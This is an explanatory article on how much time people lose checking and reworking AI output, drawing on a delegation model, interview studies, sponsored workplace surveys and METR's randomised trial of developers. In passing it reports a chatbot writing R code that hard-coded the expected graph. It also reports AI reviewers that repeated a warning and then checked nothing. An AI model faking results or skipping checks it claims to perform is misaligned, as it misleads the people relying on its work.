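A fast worker with β = 0.8 takes only 1 unit of time to do a task by hand. She does every task by hand if her α is 0.35, but at 0.36 she gives every task to the AI and spends 0.76 units checking each result. Her success rate falls only from 75% to about 74%, while her recorded checking time rises from zero to about three-quarters of the time the task used to take. An evaluator who saw only the checking time might conclude that the AI had become much more burdensome, when the worker had just found it worth using.

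The threshold at α = 0.18 in the earlier example is different because those workers delegate on both sides of it, and checking grows gradually from zero as α rises. Huang and colleagues show that checking can also jump if the initial effort finds almost nothing, for example when someone has to read a whole contract before any clause looks wrong. In another version of the model, they add a cost that rises with the square of d. Some workers then delegate only part of the time, which makes the change from manual work to delegation more gradual, but the main patterns remain.

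### When the worker gains and the institution loses

The model gives the institution, such as an employer, payoffs separate from the worker's. By default, a success gains the institution 14, a failure loses it 12, and only 30% of the worker's effort counts against its payoff. Some difference between the two is plausible, since a hospital can lose far more from a wrong diagnosis than the doctor's time is worth.

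When the weak checker switches from manual work to unchecked delegation, she saves 2.5 in effort per task and makes one more mistake in every ten tasks. The extra mistakes lower her payoff by 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 per task, so she gains 1.1 overall. They lower the institution's payoff by 0.1 × 26 = 2.6, while its share of the saved effort is only 0.75, so it loses 1.85. Its payoff falls from 6.75 to 4.9, below the minimum of 6.4 that Huang and colleagues set for a qualified worker. With the strong checker, the institution's payoff rises to about 8.5.

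Nobody in this example is lazy, biased or wrong about the AI, and the weak checker responds correctly to her own costs, so telling her to be more careful would work only if something else changed too. If the institution can observe checking, it could subsidize it. Refunding a fifth of the cost lowers the threshold for workers with β = 0.5 from α = 0.18 to 0.14. That persuades some people to check, but not the weak checker, and people may also appear to check without finding much. In their slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, Huang and colleagues also suggest protocols for checking and rules for correcting errors.

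A better AI can lower a worker's success rate. Suppose the fast worker is a weak checker, with α = 0.1. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she works by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating without checking becomes her best choice, and her success rate falls to 70%. The same improvement helps the weak checker with β = 0.5, who was already delegating. An employer would therefore have to know how people worked before the upgrade to predict its effect.

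Lijo's own model of checking has a related result. A better AI saves a worker time but doesn't reduce her mistakes until it is good enough not to check. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, while an uncaught error wastes ten hours. A worker who knows how often the AI errs should check only if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, she misses errors in about 0.85% of drafts however good the AI is, because she checks less as it improves. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, and in Huang and colleagues' example the strong checker's mistakes do fall as the AI improves.

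### Mistaken beliefs and limited time

So far, the workers have known exactly how often the AI is right. Huang and colleagues also model workers who are wrong about this rate, and calculate the results from the AI's true success rate. If workers think the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the truth is 65%, the fast worker who is a weak checker again switches from manual work to unchecked delegation. The five-point error moves her across a threshold, so her success rate falls by ten points, from 75% to 65%, and her own payoff falls from 3.5 to 3.1. The strong checker with β = 0.5 makes the same mistake but only checks a little less, and his success rate falls by about one point.

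Underestimating the AI has the opposite effect, leading more people to work by hand. This prevents some harmful delegation, but good checkers miss out on gains.

Lijo tested how overtrust affects AI reviewers checking drafts written by another AI. Each draft had nine figures, and the reviewer could look up any of them in company filings. The true error rate was 30%. Reviewers told the true rate let no wrong figures through. Reviewers told the rate was 3% looked up about seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts. Based on the times given in their instructions, they saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work. Adding a warning that the stated error rate was unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer repeated the warning and then checked nothing. The experiment used a single model that had been told how much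 time checking takes and errors add, so it supports the logic of the argument but isn't evidence about people.

A shortage of time can have the same effect as overtrust. Huang and colleagues cap the effort a worker can plan to spend on a task at 0.6, not counting any redoing. Doing the task by hand takes the fast worker an effort of 1, so the cap rules it out. If she is a weak checker, she delegates without checking, and her success rate falls from 75% to 65%. A strong checker who works equally fast has to cut his checking from 0.79 to 0.6, but his success rate falls only from 81% to 79%.

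In the model, user capacity includes both time and the ability to find errors, so people with little of either may record the least checking and end up with the most mistakes. The model can't show how many such people there are, because that requires measurements of actual users.

### How realistic the assumptions are

People seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, at least roughly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer paid more. This fits the model, but anyone can check a maze solution by tracing the route, which isn't true of most questions people bring to an assistant.

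People's own accounts of when they check are less tidy. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a chatbot tells them and 51% said they do so selectively. Many of their reasons were sensible, such as the consequences of a mistake or the demands of a university essay. But some checked only when an answer looked strange, and one said, "I follow my gut instinct". Checking only strange-looking answers saves effort but misses errors that look normal, such as the chatbots' outdated ballot deadlines.

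The model also assumes that α doesn't depend on how often the AI errs. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment where 10% of the images contained a target, they missed more than half of the targets. If checking AI output works the same way, people will miss a larger share of errors as the AI improves, and residual error will fall more slowly than the AI's error rate.

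Checking can also do harm, but the model leaves this out by assuming that workers never reject a correct answer. To show how real data could supply the model's parameters, Huang and colleagues used records of a clinician reading X-rays with and without AI. They dropped the cases in which the AI was right and the clinician was wrong, to fit the model's assumption. In 17 of the 38 remaining cases, the clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The AI alone did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with AI in 15. From this they estimated an α of 0.11, close to that of the weak checker, though a difference of one or two cases is very little evidence.

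In the same example, an adjustment to the timing changes the net burden from positive to negative. The clinician took longer per case with AI than without it, so the net burden was initially positive. Huang and colleagues attributed part of that time to entering answers and using the interface, and subtracted it. For each case where the clinician left the AI's answer unchanged, they subtracted the average time of a whole unaided reading. This probably removes too much, since an unaided reading includes the diagnosis as well as the typing. After the subtraction, the estimated cost with AI was 116.8, compared with 172.5 without it, which made the net burden negative. They present this as an illustration of the method, not a test of the model.

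Finally, the model covers one worker doing one task once, so it leaves out how people get better at checking, lose skill or learn from earlier mistakes. Real users have to find out how often an AI is wrong, and they can also misjudge how much time it saves them. Developers in a trial that Lijo re-analysed were off by about 40 percentage points. Lijo also calculates that someone who wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error has to check 352 drafts and find no errors. The weak checker, who never checks, would get no such evidence from her own work and would learn about the AI's errors only if someone who later used that work complained.

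## Interviews about the work of using AI

Huang and colleagues' model treats checking as a single amount of effort. In interviews, people who use AI describe more varied work, such as phoning an office to confirm an answer, retyping a number the software garbled, or deciding whether to tell a supervisor they used a chatbot. Chat logs don't record most of this, so researchers have to ask about it. Two studies from 2025 sort people's answers into learning, compliance and psychological costs. A 2026 study of graduate students uses other categories but covers much of the same work.

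### Applicants for food benefits

*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* reports interviews with ten people who had applied for SNAP, the US food stamp program, and had been rejected at least once. The researchers built a prototype assistant on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, gave it Indiana's policy manual and told it to say when it was unsure. In hour-long video calls, participants described their past dealings with the program, read a mock rejection letter, tried the prototype and compared it with human caseworkers.

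Participants thought an assistant like the prototype could relieve several burdens they already faced. Some had spent hours in phone queues, and vague rejection letters had left applicants guessing what to fix before they reapplied. The prototype answered at once and in plain language. It also spared people the embarrassment of asking a person, and one participant said, "you can ask questions all day long and it's not gonna care".

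The new costs depended on how much people trusted the AI and in what respect. The study separates trust in the AI's competence (it can do the job), integrity (it is honest and follows acceptable principles) and benevolence (it has the user's interests at heart).

| | Doubts about competence | Doubts about integrity | Doubts about benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning costs | Judging whether the answers are good enough to justify sharing data | Finding out who runs the system and where the data go | Working out how the AI might interpret what one tells it |
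| Compliance costs | Confirming answers with the benefits office | Tracing answers to an official source | None reported |
| Psychological costs | Worry that it will get complicated cases wrong | Worry about bias and unethical decisions | Fear of strict rulings; feeling that nobody is listening |

The compliance costs could cancel much of the chatbot's benefit. One participant looked forward to using it instead of spending an hour on hold, but also said they would check its answers on the website and with a call to the SNAP office. If that call also takes an hour, the chatbot saves no time. The same person regularly emailed sensitive details to caseworkers, but would phone to ask whether it was safe to give an AI a case number.

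Trust in AI can also make dealing with it less stressful. A participant who said a caseworker had put a false income in their file expected an AI to be neutral. Another felt that an online system would judge applicants by "parameters", while a person would at least listen. The first participant would probably find an AI caseworker less stressful than a human one, while the second would probably find it more stressful.

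People who trust too little mainly lose time and worry more. They check correct answers, study the privacy rules, or go without useful help. Trusting too much causes less work and worry at first, and five of the ten participants accepted the prototype's answers without checking. But SNAP recipients have to report changes such as a higher income, and those who don't can lose their benefits or face fraud charges. Someone misled by a chatbot into thinking a pay rise didn't matter would discover the mistake much later. Too much trust in an AI's integrity can also lead people to disclose more than is safe, and the researchers warn that people could come to depend on a chatbot that seems to care.

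The researchers suggest that the five may have trusted the prototype too much but didn't formally test its accuracy, so this is hard to judge. Participants also had little reason to check the answers, since nobody's benefits depended on them. Several of the participants' fears were about an AI that decides cases, but the prototype only gave information. Nine of the ten participants had a bachelor's or professional degree, so they were probably better able to check an answer than many SNAP applicants.

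### A power company's call centre

*Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* studied staff who already had an assistant at work, whereas the SNAP applicants were mostly predicting how they would use one. Researchers spent a week at a regional call centre of a Chinese power-grid company, then interviewed 13 representatives at their desks, watching their screens and asking for demonstrations when needed. The assistant transcribed calls as they happened, drafted the record of each call and labelled the caller's emotions.

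It saved representatives some effort, since they could scroll back to an address instead of memorizing it. When one representative's headset failed and they could no longer hear the caller, they kept the conversation going by reading the transcript.

The study counts the assistant's recognition problems as a learning burden because staff had to adapt to them. The assistant had trouble with Cantonese and strong accents, and it broke phone numbers into pieces. In calls of more than half an hour, it might transcribe only the first 10 or 15 minutes. The study counts cutting wordy drafts and rewording them in the centre's standard terms as a compliance burden. Staff also had to correct addresses, which the system used to choose the local unit responsible for the job. The psychological burden was mostly frustration at redundant text that got in the way during busy periods. Most representatives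 ignored the emotion labels, and one said the system merely judged by volume.

Some of what the study calls a learning burden looks more like a compliance burden. A learning burden should shrink with practice, but a representative has to retype a broken-up phone number no matter how well they know the system. An employer who took the label literally might offer training when the remedy is better software.

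A team leader with ten years' experience said of the drafts that, after all the editing, "I might've done it faster by just typing it myself". A colleague with four months' experience said they couldn't do without the transcript. The two were discussing different features, but experience may also matter, since a veteran can write a call record unaided more quickly and so has less to gain from a draft. Two people are too few to establish this. The researchers didn't time the work or analyse usage logs, and they left open whether the assistant raised or lowered psychological burden overall.

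### Graduate students who kept using chatbots

Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students who also worked as researchers at a US university. All but one used language models. The interviews, held between May and September 2025, covered what the students used AI for, when it had failed them, how their trust had changed and whether they told anyone. The paper describes a cycle in which a failure alerts someone to a risk, and the person does some work to manage it and then finds a reason to accept the remaining risk, until the next failure starts the cycle again.

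Chatbots created practical risks by inventing sources and misreading requests. One advised a student to sterilize frogs with ethanol, which would have killed the frogs. Students responded by rephrasing their requests, breaking tasks into steps and checking answers elsewhere. One student opened several chatbots at once to compare their replies.

Internal risks concern the user's own mind, such as losing a skill or relying too much on AI. Nearly all the interviewees managed these risks by doing some tasks without AI. Social risks come from other people's judgment and from a lack of rules. One student openly used a chatbot to translate in a bar but told few people in the lab about using it for work.

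One doctoral student ran into several of these risks. They had asked ChatGPT for so much statistical code that they forgot how to set up a data frame, the basic table in R. Later they spent two hours prompting for a complicated operation they didn't understand well enough to describe. They gave up prompting and learned it from documentation and videos in half an hour. If half an hour would have been enough from the start, using AI added two hours to the task. Soon afterwards, the student discovered that a graph stayed the same when the data changed, because the AI had written a function that generated the expected result. The student now turns to AI only after trying other sources.

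Viana and colleagues interpret continued use as compliance under pressure from competitors, workloads and, for some, the demand for fluent English. Many of the students do face that pressure, but people can feel pushed into using a tool and still gain from it. 29 of the students also justified their use by its efficiency, and one said it saved hours a day. Viana and colleagues also ask why people would keep defending a tool if its benefits clearly outweighed its risks. But the interviewer asked about failures and growing reliance, which would prompt most people to defend themselves, so the defences are weak evidence that the tool isn't worth using.

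### The extra work of supervising agents

Agents add work before and after the task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Some developers maintained instruction files or lists of things the agent must never delete. Before the agent started, they agreed on a plan with it and split the task into pieces small enough to test. One described "over explaining" even obvious points, such as which programming language to use.

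After an agent fixed a fault, developers felt they had to review the whole result again, because the fix might have changed other parts of the program. Counting only the minutes spent asking for the fix would leave out most of this work. Few developers watched the agents work, perhaps because the tasks they had assigned were so small.

People may forget to mention routine steps in an interview, so it helps to watch them work too. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers using agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw how they supervised the work. The stages they identified include waiting for the agent, much as citizens wait in a queue, and updating instructions for reuse. Updating instructions takes time once but can save the developer from repeating an explanation in later tasks.

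### What counts as a cost

The SNAP, call-centre and graduate-student studies all count checking as work. They differ more on psychological costs. For SNAP applicants, these were mainly fears about how an AI would treat them. Call-centre staff got irritated during calls, and some graduate students felt ashamed of using AI at all or worried about what it was doing to their abilities.

Psychological and compliance costs can also be hard to separate. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* draws on 21 interviews at a Danish software company. One engineer said of AI, "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong". Engineers remained responsible for code they hadn't written, so some read it line by line. Clearer rules about responsibility might reduce both the anxiety and the checking, even if the AI made as many mistakes.

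Lost skills don't fit easily into any of the three costs. Losing a skill takes none of the user's time while the AI is working, and may even result from the time the AI saves, but it leaves the user less capable. The student who had forgotten basic R would also have found it harder to recognize faulty R code. A trial that measures one afternoon's work can record the time saved without detecting the skills lost later.

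Some costs would remain even if the AI made no errors. Students who hid their use feared that people would doubt the work was theirs, and more accurate output wouldn't help with that. Businesses would also still have to answer to clients for what they send out. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*. Most of the important work was making a draft defensible enough to send to a client, which the researchers call "release work". Drafting was rarely the hard part. The interviews date from 2023, so some of the errors they describe may be rarer now.

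### Giving up

Besides the student who didn't use AI at all, 22 of the 36 students in Viana and colleagues' study had stopped using it for some purposes because of the trouble involved, but still used it for others. One stopped using AI to find research papers because it kept inventing them. The student estimated that sorting the real papers from the fake ones would "take me as much time or more" than finding papers another way. Some workers in Abdulhamid and colleagues' study also stopped using AI for a purpose when its output wasn't worth the effort of repairing.

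This kind of giving up is easy to miss in usage data. The student who stopped searching for papers kept using the chatbot, so they would still count as a user, and their last search would look like any other request.

Giving up on AI for a task can even make the records look better. Suppose a student uses a chatbot for ten tasks a week. Eight take five minutes each, including checking, and two literature searches take 45 minutes each. The average is 13 minutes. If she goes back to doing the searches by hand, the average for the tasks she still gives the chatbot falls to five minutes. An evaluator might conclude that the chatbot had become much easier to use, even though it hadn't changed and she was still spending an hour or more a week on the searches.

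Giving up may be the right decision for the student, and it can reduce her net burden from then on. But she has still lost the time she spent finding out that the chatbot was no good for the task. A student who gave up on literature searches in 2025 might also get better results from today's chatbots, but she is unlikely to notice the improvement if she has stopped trying.

### Frequency, size and net effect

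Interviews can uncover a kind of work that no one thought to measure, and why people do it or refuse to. They are much less useful for finding out how common that work is. In the graduate-student study, 35 of 36 participants reported false output. The interview guide included a question about whether a tool had ever given them a "fact" that turned out to be false, so someone who remembered one case from the past two years counted the same as someone who encountered one every day.

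Interviewing more people makes it easier to count how many mention a problem, but not how often it happens to them. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used the model to interview 80,508 people in 159 countries about what they wanted from AI and what they feared. Anthropic describes them as Claude users, so the study probably included few people who had found Claude too much trouble and stopped using it. An earlier trial with 1,250 professionals was closer in purpose to the smaller studies, because Anthropic wanted to know how people used Claude's output and how they felt about it.

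The size of the costs is also uncertain. The doctoral student reported the two lost hours from memory, and people are more likely to remember an afternoon like that than the many times a chatbot fixed a line of code in seconds. Interviewers who ask about failures will also hear more about them.

Even a long and accurate list of burdens doesn't show that AI adds work overall. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and half of them both reported a lighter workload with agents and found five or more kinds of supervision work very or extremely demanding. Those answers are compatible because supervising an agent can be demanding (a gross burden) while the agent still reduces work overall (the net burden). The call-centre team leader who thought typing would have been faster was making a claim about net burden, which someone could test by timing both methods.

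## Workplace surveys of checking and rework

Surveys can collect estimates from thousands of workers of the time they lose to faulty AI output. Since September 2025, several have produced high figures: $9 million a year for a large company, 37% of the time AI saves, and 6.4 hours a week. Companies that sell coaching or office software sponsored most of these surveys. The surveys differ in whether they measure the work of people who use AI or of colleagues who receive the results.

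### The $9 million estimate

BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. They coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% of respondents had received workslop in the past month and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. Recipients spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each incident. *Is AI-generated 'workslop' to blame for a lack of productivity gains?* (Nolan, 2025) reports that just under half of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level.

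*Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) quotes the main question in full. Without using the word "workslop", it had respondents estimate how much of the work they received from colleagues in the past month seemed to be AI-generated and looked complete but was unhelpful, low quality or careless. Respondents had to guess whether AI was involved, and the signs the question mentioned, such as "overly long, hard to read, fancy", were common in office documents long before chatbots. Collins also notes that 10% of respondents said workslop made the sender seem more creative, capable and trustworthy, so some may not have been reading carefully.

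From the time estimates and respondents' self-reported salaries, the researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month. For a company with 10,000 employees, that gives

$186 × 40% × 10,000 × 12 months ≈ $8.9 million a year

Some accounts give the total as "over $9 million", which fits the 41% prevalence that SHRM, an association for human resources staff, reports from the same survey. Multiplying by 40% is correct only if $186 is the average for people who received workslop. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* calls it the monthly cost "per employee", but if that were literally true, the total would be $22 million.

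The $186 must also cover more than one incident a month, because a single incident would imply pay of $96 an hour. At $40 an hour, it covers about 2.4 incidents. BetterUp estimates that 15.4% of work received is workslop. If recipients get it at that rate, 2.4 incidents implies about 16 pieces of work a month from colleagues, which seems very few given that the question counted emails. People may have recalled only the workslop that caused real trouble, in which case two hours is typical of bad incidents and not of workslop in general.

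The other steps assume, as is ordinary for this kind of estimate, that the month is typical, that other companies resemble the sample, and that an hour is worth an hour's pay. The most important assumption is that, without AI, recipients would have spent no time fixing colleagues' work.

### An extra 20 minutes

Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, gave a very different comparison to the journalist Jacobs, who was writing for the accountancy body ACCA. He said each incident took nearly two hours, "about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI". So recipients would have spent about 96 of the 116 minutes anyway, presumably on a weak draft the sender had written without AI.

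If only the extra 20 minutes are counted, the monthly cost falls from $186 to $32, and the company's annual cost falls from $8.9 million to about $1.5 million. The article reports the extra 20 minutes but then repeats the $9 million figure unadjusted.

The lower figure assumes that AI made each incident longer but didn't make incidents more common. When a colleague sends a report that nobody would have written without AI, the baseline is zero and all 116 minutes are extra. If a quarter of incidents were like that, the average extra time would be 44 minutes and the annual cost about $3.4 million. The 20 minutes probably also comes from recipients guessing how long a document that doesn't exist would have taken them, so none of these totals is very firm.

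The economists Fahn and Li suggest that AI could add time because it can make a careless draft look as good as a careful one. Length, polish and coherence used to be imperfect signs of the effort behind a document, so readers could often spot weak work quickly. Now they may read several pages before finding out whether the work was careful.

The extra 20 minutes counts only the recipient's time. If the sender saved half an hour by using AI, the two of them together are ten minutes ahead, although the recipient is worse off. Collins objects more broadly that BetterUp asked about bad AI work but not about good AI work that saved the recipient time. BetterUp calls its $9 million "a floor, not a ceiling" because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover. Those harms may be real, since 32% of recipients said they wouldn't want to work with the sender again. But as an estimate of the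 time that AI adds, $9 million looks much more like an upper limit.

### Workday's 37%

Workday, which sells software for human resources and finance, concludes in *Beyond Productivity* that rework offsets about 37% of the time people save with AI. Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people for Workday in November 2025. Half were directors or above, and all worked at organizations with at least 150 employees and $100 million in revenue.

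According to the method note at the end of Workday's (2026) full report, respondents estimated how much time they personally saved by using AI, and how much they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output "received from others". Workday divided the second total by the first. The rework total therefore excludes time employees spent checking their own AI output, although the press release's description of rework as "fixing mistakes, rewriting content, and double-checking outputs from generic tools" sounds as if it includes that time.

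The ratio makes sense for a company as a whole. If one employee saves ten hours by making quick slide decks and her colleagues spend 3.7 hours repairing them, the company saves a net 6.3 hours. The ratio is much less useful for judging individuals, because one person may save the time while others do the repairs. Workday nevertheless sorts respondents into four types by how much time they save and how much they spend correcting. It finds that the most enthusiastic users do a lot of correcting, and attributes this to how rigorously they check AI output. If the sorting used the same question as the 37%, a simpler explanation is that enthusiasts have colleagues who also use AI a lot.

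Workday also writes that only 14% of employees "consistently achieve net-positive outcomes from AI use". But 85% of employees reported saving between one and seven hours a week, and the average loss to rework was well under half of the saving, so the 14% figure does not mean that the other 86% lose time. According to Workday, a "highly engaged" employee loses 1.5 weeks a year, or a little over an hour a week.

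### Botsitting and other work on one's own output

People report spending much more time on AI output they asked for themselves. Glean, which sells an assistant that searches a company's internal documents, surveyed 6,000 full-time computer-based workers in the US, UK and Australia in December 2025 and January 2026. *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (Glean, 2026) reports that they spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", the work of making AI usable. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* breaks this down into 2.3 hours supplying context, 2.2 supervising output and 1.7 debugging mistakes, all of them compliance costs. In the title of its press release, Glean blames lack of context, the problem its own product addresses, but workers spent almost as long supervising output as supplying context.

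Glean compares the 6.4 hours of botsitting with the 11 hours that workers say they save, and concludes that more than half of the saving "comes back in another form". That is correct only if respondents thought of how fast the AI writes and ignored their own time when they estimated the saving. Botsitting was 37% of their time with AI, so they spent about 17 hours a week with it. If the same work would have taken 28 hours by hand, a worker would naturally say that she saved 11 hours. The 17 hours already include botsitting, so subtracting it again would wrongly reduce her saving to 4.6 hours.

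Some of this work is worth doing. In *Botsitting*, Crick (2026) describes a journal article he co-wrote whose title calls botsitting "value-enabling" labour. Glean also accepts that people should check a high-stakes analysis. It found that 41% of workers sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain, and that 12% knowingly pass on output they believe is wrong. Those workers may well report less botsitting than careful colleagues.

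Zapier, which sells software for automating office tasks, uses "workslop" to mean AI output that the users themselves have to revise. *Most workers spend 3+ hours per week cleaning up AI workslop* (Boulette, 2026) reports that respondents to Zapier's survey spent an average of 4.5 hours a week on revisions, yet 92% said AI made them more productive. People with AI training from their employer spent five hours a week on revisions, while people without training spent only two. An employer who looked only at those hours would think the training had made things worse, but 94% of the trained group reported a productivity gain, compared with 69% of the untrained group. Boulette's explanation is that trained people use AI more, and for work where mistakes matter.

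The Zapier (2026) sample consisted of AI users at US companies with at least 250 employees, so it left out anyone who had tried AI and given up on it.

Tech.co, a website that reviews business software, asked 300 owners and chief executives of small and medium-sized businesses how long they spent reviewing, editing or fact-checking for every hour of AI use. The average was about 16 minutes, or 26% of an hour. Tech.co then reported that rework takes 26% of the time saved, but the 26% is a share of the time spent using AI. Sixteen minutes of checking is 9% of the time saved if an hour of AI use saves three hours, and more than half if it saves 30 minutes.

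Accountants have particular reason to check AI output, and in Zapier's survey finance and accounting staff averaged 4.6 hours a week on revisions. *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that checking takes up some, but not all, of the time accountants save. Hours of checking can also rise because people get more done. In a study of 277 accountants described in the Journal of Accountancy, those who used generative AI recorded 55% more weekly client support than those who didn't. An accountant who serves more clients might spend more time checking each week but less time per client.

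The title of Cawley (2026), *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*, makes a much stronger claim. If "actual work" means everything else in a 40-hour week, correcting would have to take more than 20 hours. Only 11% of workers in Zapier's survey spent ten hours or more. Glean's data support a narrower comparison, in which people spent 37% of their time with AI on botsitting and 36% on producing work with it.

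### Estimates from researchers with less to sell

For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 about ten common work tasks. The polling company Ipsos recruited the panel by sampling home addresses, which represents the workforce better than an online sample of volunteers. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5%. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, though in some cases workers may have been doing more of the task or doing it better.

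Glean, by contrast, reports that 36% of AI sessions need substantial rework or a complete restart. Both figures could be right, because someone who restarts a conversation twice before getting a good draft has had a bad session but only needs to make minor edits to the final output. Epoch AI also found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time, so light editing doesn't prove that the net burden is low.

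University researchers have also studied the work that colleagues pass on. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed a survey of 412 employees at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Of the 299 who answered a question about colleagues' material, 55% had handled some that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely to have done so than other staff (73% against 50%), but reported no more benefit from AI. JetBrains also sells AI tools and employs several of the researchers, but it doesn't obviously gain from a high estimate of the time this work takes.

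Technical staff who used coding agents reported saving a median of ten hours in the past week. That figure covers only the time their own tool saved them or took up, so it leaves out the time they spent on colleagues' AI material and any mental strain. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". Of these users, 31% said agents increased their cognitive load and 51% said agents reduced it, and the ratings had almost no relation to the hours saved.

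When Agarwal and colleagues asked respondents what had lost them time, 49% of the 67 usable answers described wrong or low-quality output, 21% prompting and supplying context, and 18% verification. These shares count complaints, not the hours each problem takes. *The Illusion of Relief* (2026), an academic survey of software practitioners, has a similar limitation. It found that 54.5% said they saved at least four hours a week and 36.4% agreed that excessive iterations required more review or control. It measured the savings in hours but the extra review only as agreement with a statement, so the time spent on review can't be subtracted from the time saved.

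### The surveys in hours a week

Much of the disagreement between the headline figures disappears when we convert them to hours a week and separate people who fix colleagues' AI output from people who fix their own.

| Survey | Whose output | Published figure | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterUp and Stanford | Colleagues' | $186 a month per affected employee | About 1.1, at $40 an hour |
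| Workday | Colleagues' | 1.5 weeks a year per highly engaged employee | About 1.2 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Colleagues' | 1.6 hours a week | 1.6 |
| Boulette, for Zapier | Mostly their own | 4.5 hours a week | 4.5 |
| Tech.co | Mostly their own | 16 minutes per hour of AI use | About 4.6, at 17 hours of AI use |
| Glean | Mostly their own | 6.4 hours a week | 6.4 |

The conversions are rough, and the 17 hours of AI use in Tech.co's row comes from Glean's respondents, who may use AI more than small-business owners do. Adding the two kinds of work could count some hours twice, because Zapier's and Glean's respondents may have included time spent on colleagues' drafts.

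Answers could also be similar because respondents make similar mistakes. Every figure in the table relies on people's memory of work they did in scattered minutes between other things. Respondents also have to decide what counts. Someone who spends five minutes editing an AI-written email might count all five as rework, although she would have spent three revising her own. Several surveys lose more detail by offering ranges and using the midpoints. Tech.co, for example, treats any answer between five and 15 minutes as ten.

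Time saved is even harder to estimate, because people have to imagine how long the task would have taken without AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI but thought they were faster. Percentages such as Workday's are very sensitive to such errors. If employees who believe they save ten hours really save five, the same 3.7 hours of rework takes up 74% of the saving.

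The sponsors' interests probably affect the choice of questions and remedies more than the raw answers. BetterUp, which sells coaching, recommends building trust and confidence. Glean recommends better context, and Zapier recommends connecting AI tools to each other. Each company also needs AI to seem worth paying for, which may be why they tend to publish a large saving alongside a large loss.

A better questionnaire would ask about one task at a time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) asked people how many hours they actually worked, excluding breaks, and had them choose their main tasks from a list for their occupation. Respondents then reported how AI had changed the weekly time for each task and, separately, whether their output had changed. Researchers can therefore distinguish a worker who finishes the same reports in less time from one who writes more reports in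 the same time. They could ask about checking and about colleagues' drafts in the same way, though respondents would still have to remember how long the work used to take.

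## Randomised trials of total working time

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each task to be done with or without AI and time it from start to finish, so they don't have to rely on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. The time with AI includes everything needed to get a usable result, such as writing prompts, waiting, re-explaining, checking, correcting, and sometimes giving up and doing the task by hand. Subtracting the average time without AI from the average time with it gives the net burden in minutes, and researchers don't have to decide which minutes count as checking.

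Random assignment matters because people normally choose which tasks to give to AI. If they choose mainly easy ones, those tasks will go quickly whether or not the AI helps.

A trial still leaves out residual error, strain and other people's time unless researchers measure them separately.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known trial of this kind found that AI made experienced open-source developers slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran it for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools in early 2025 but are far behind today's.

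The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed real tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. AI was optional on 136 tasks and forbidden on the other 110. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. The developers recorded their time on each task, including time spent on changes that code reviewers requested.

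AI increased the developers' time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had forecast a 24% reduction. After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them time, estimating a 20% reduction. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers a 38% reduction.

The 19% comes from a regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

AI is 1 for tasks on which developers could use it and 0 for the rest, and the forecast is the developer's own estimate of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 gives an increase of 19%. Including the forecast corrects for some chance imbalance in the random assignment, because developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for the tasks with AI and 106 for the rest. Without that correction, the ratio of the average completion times gives an increase of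 34%.

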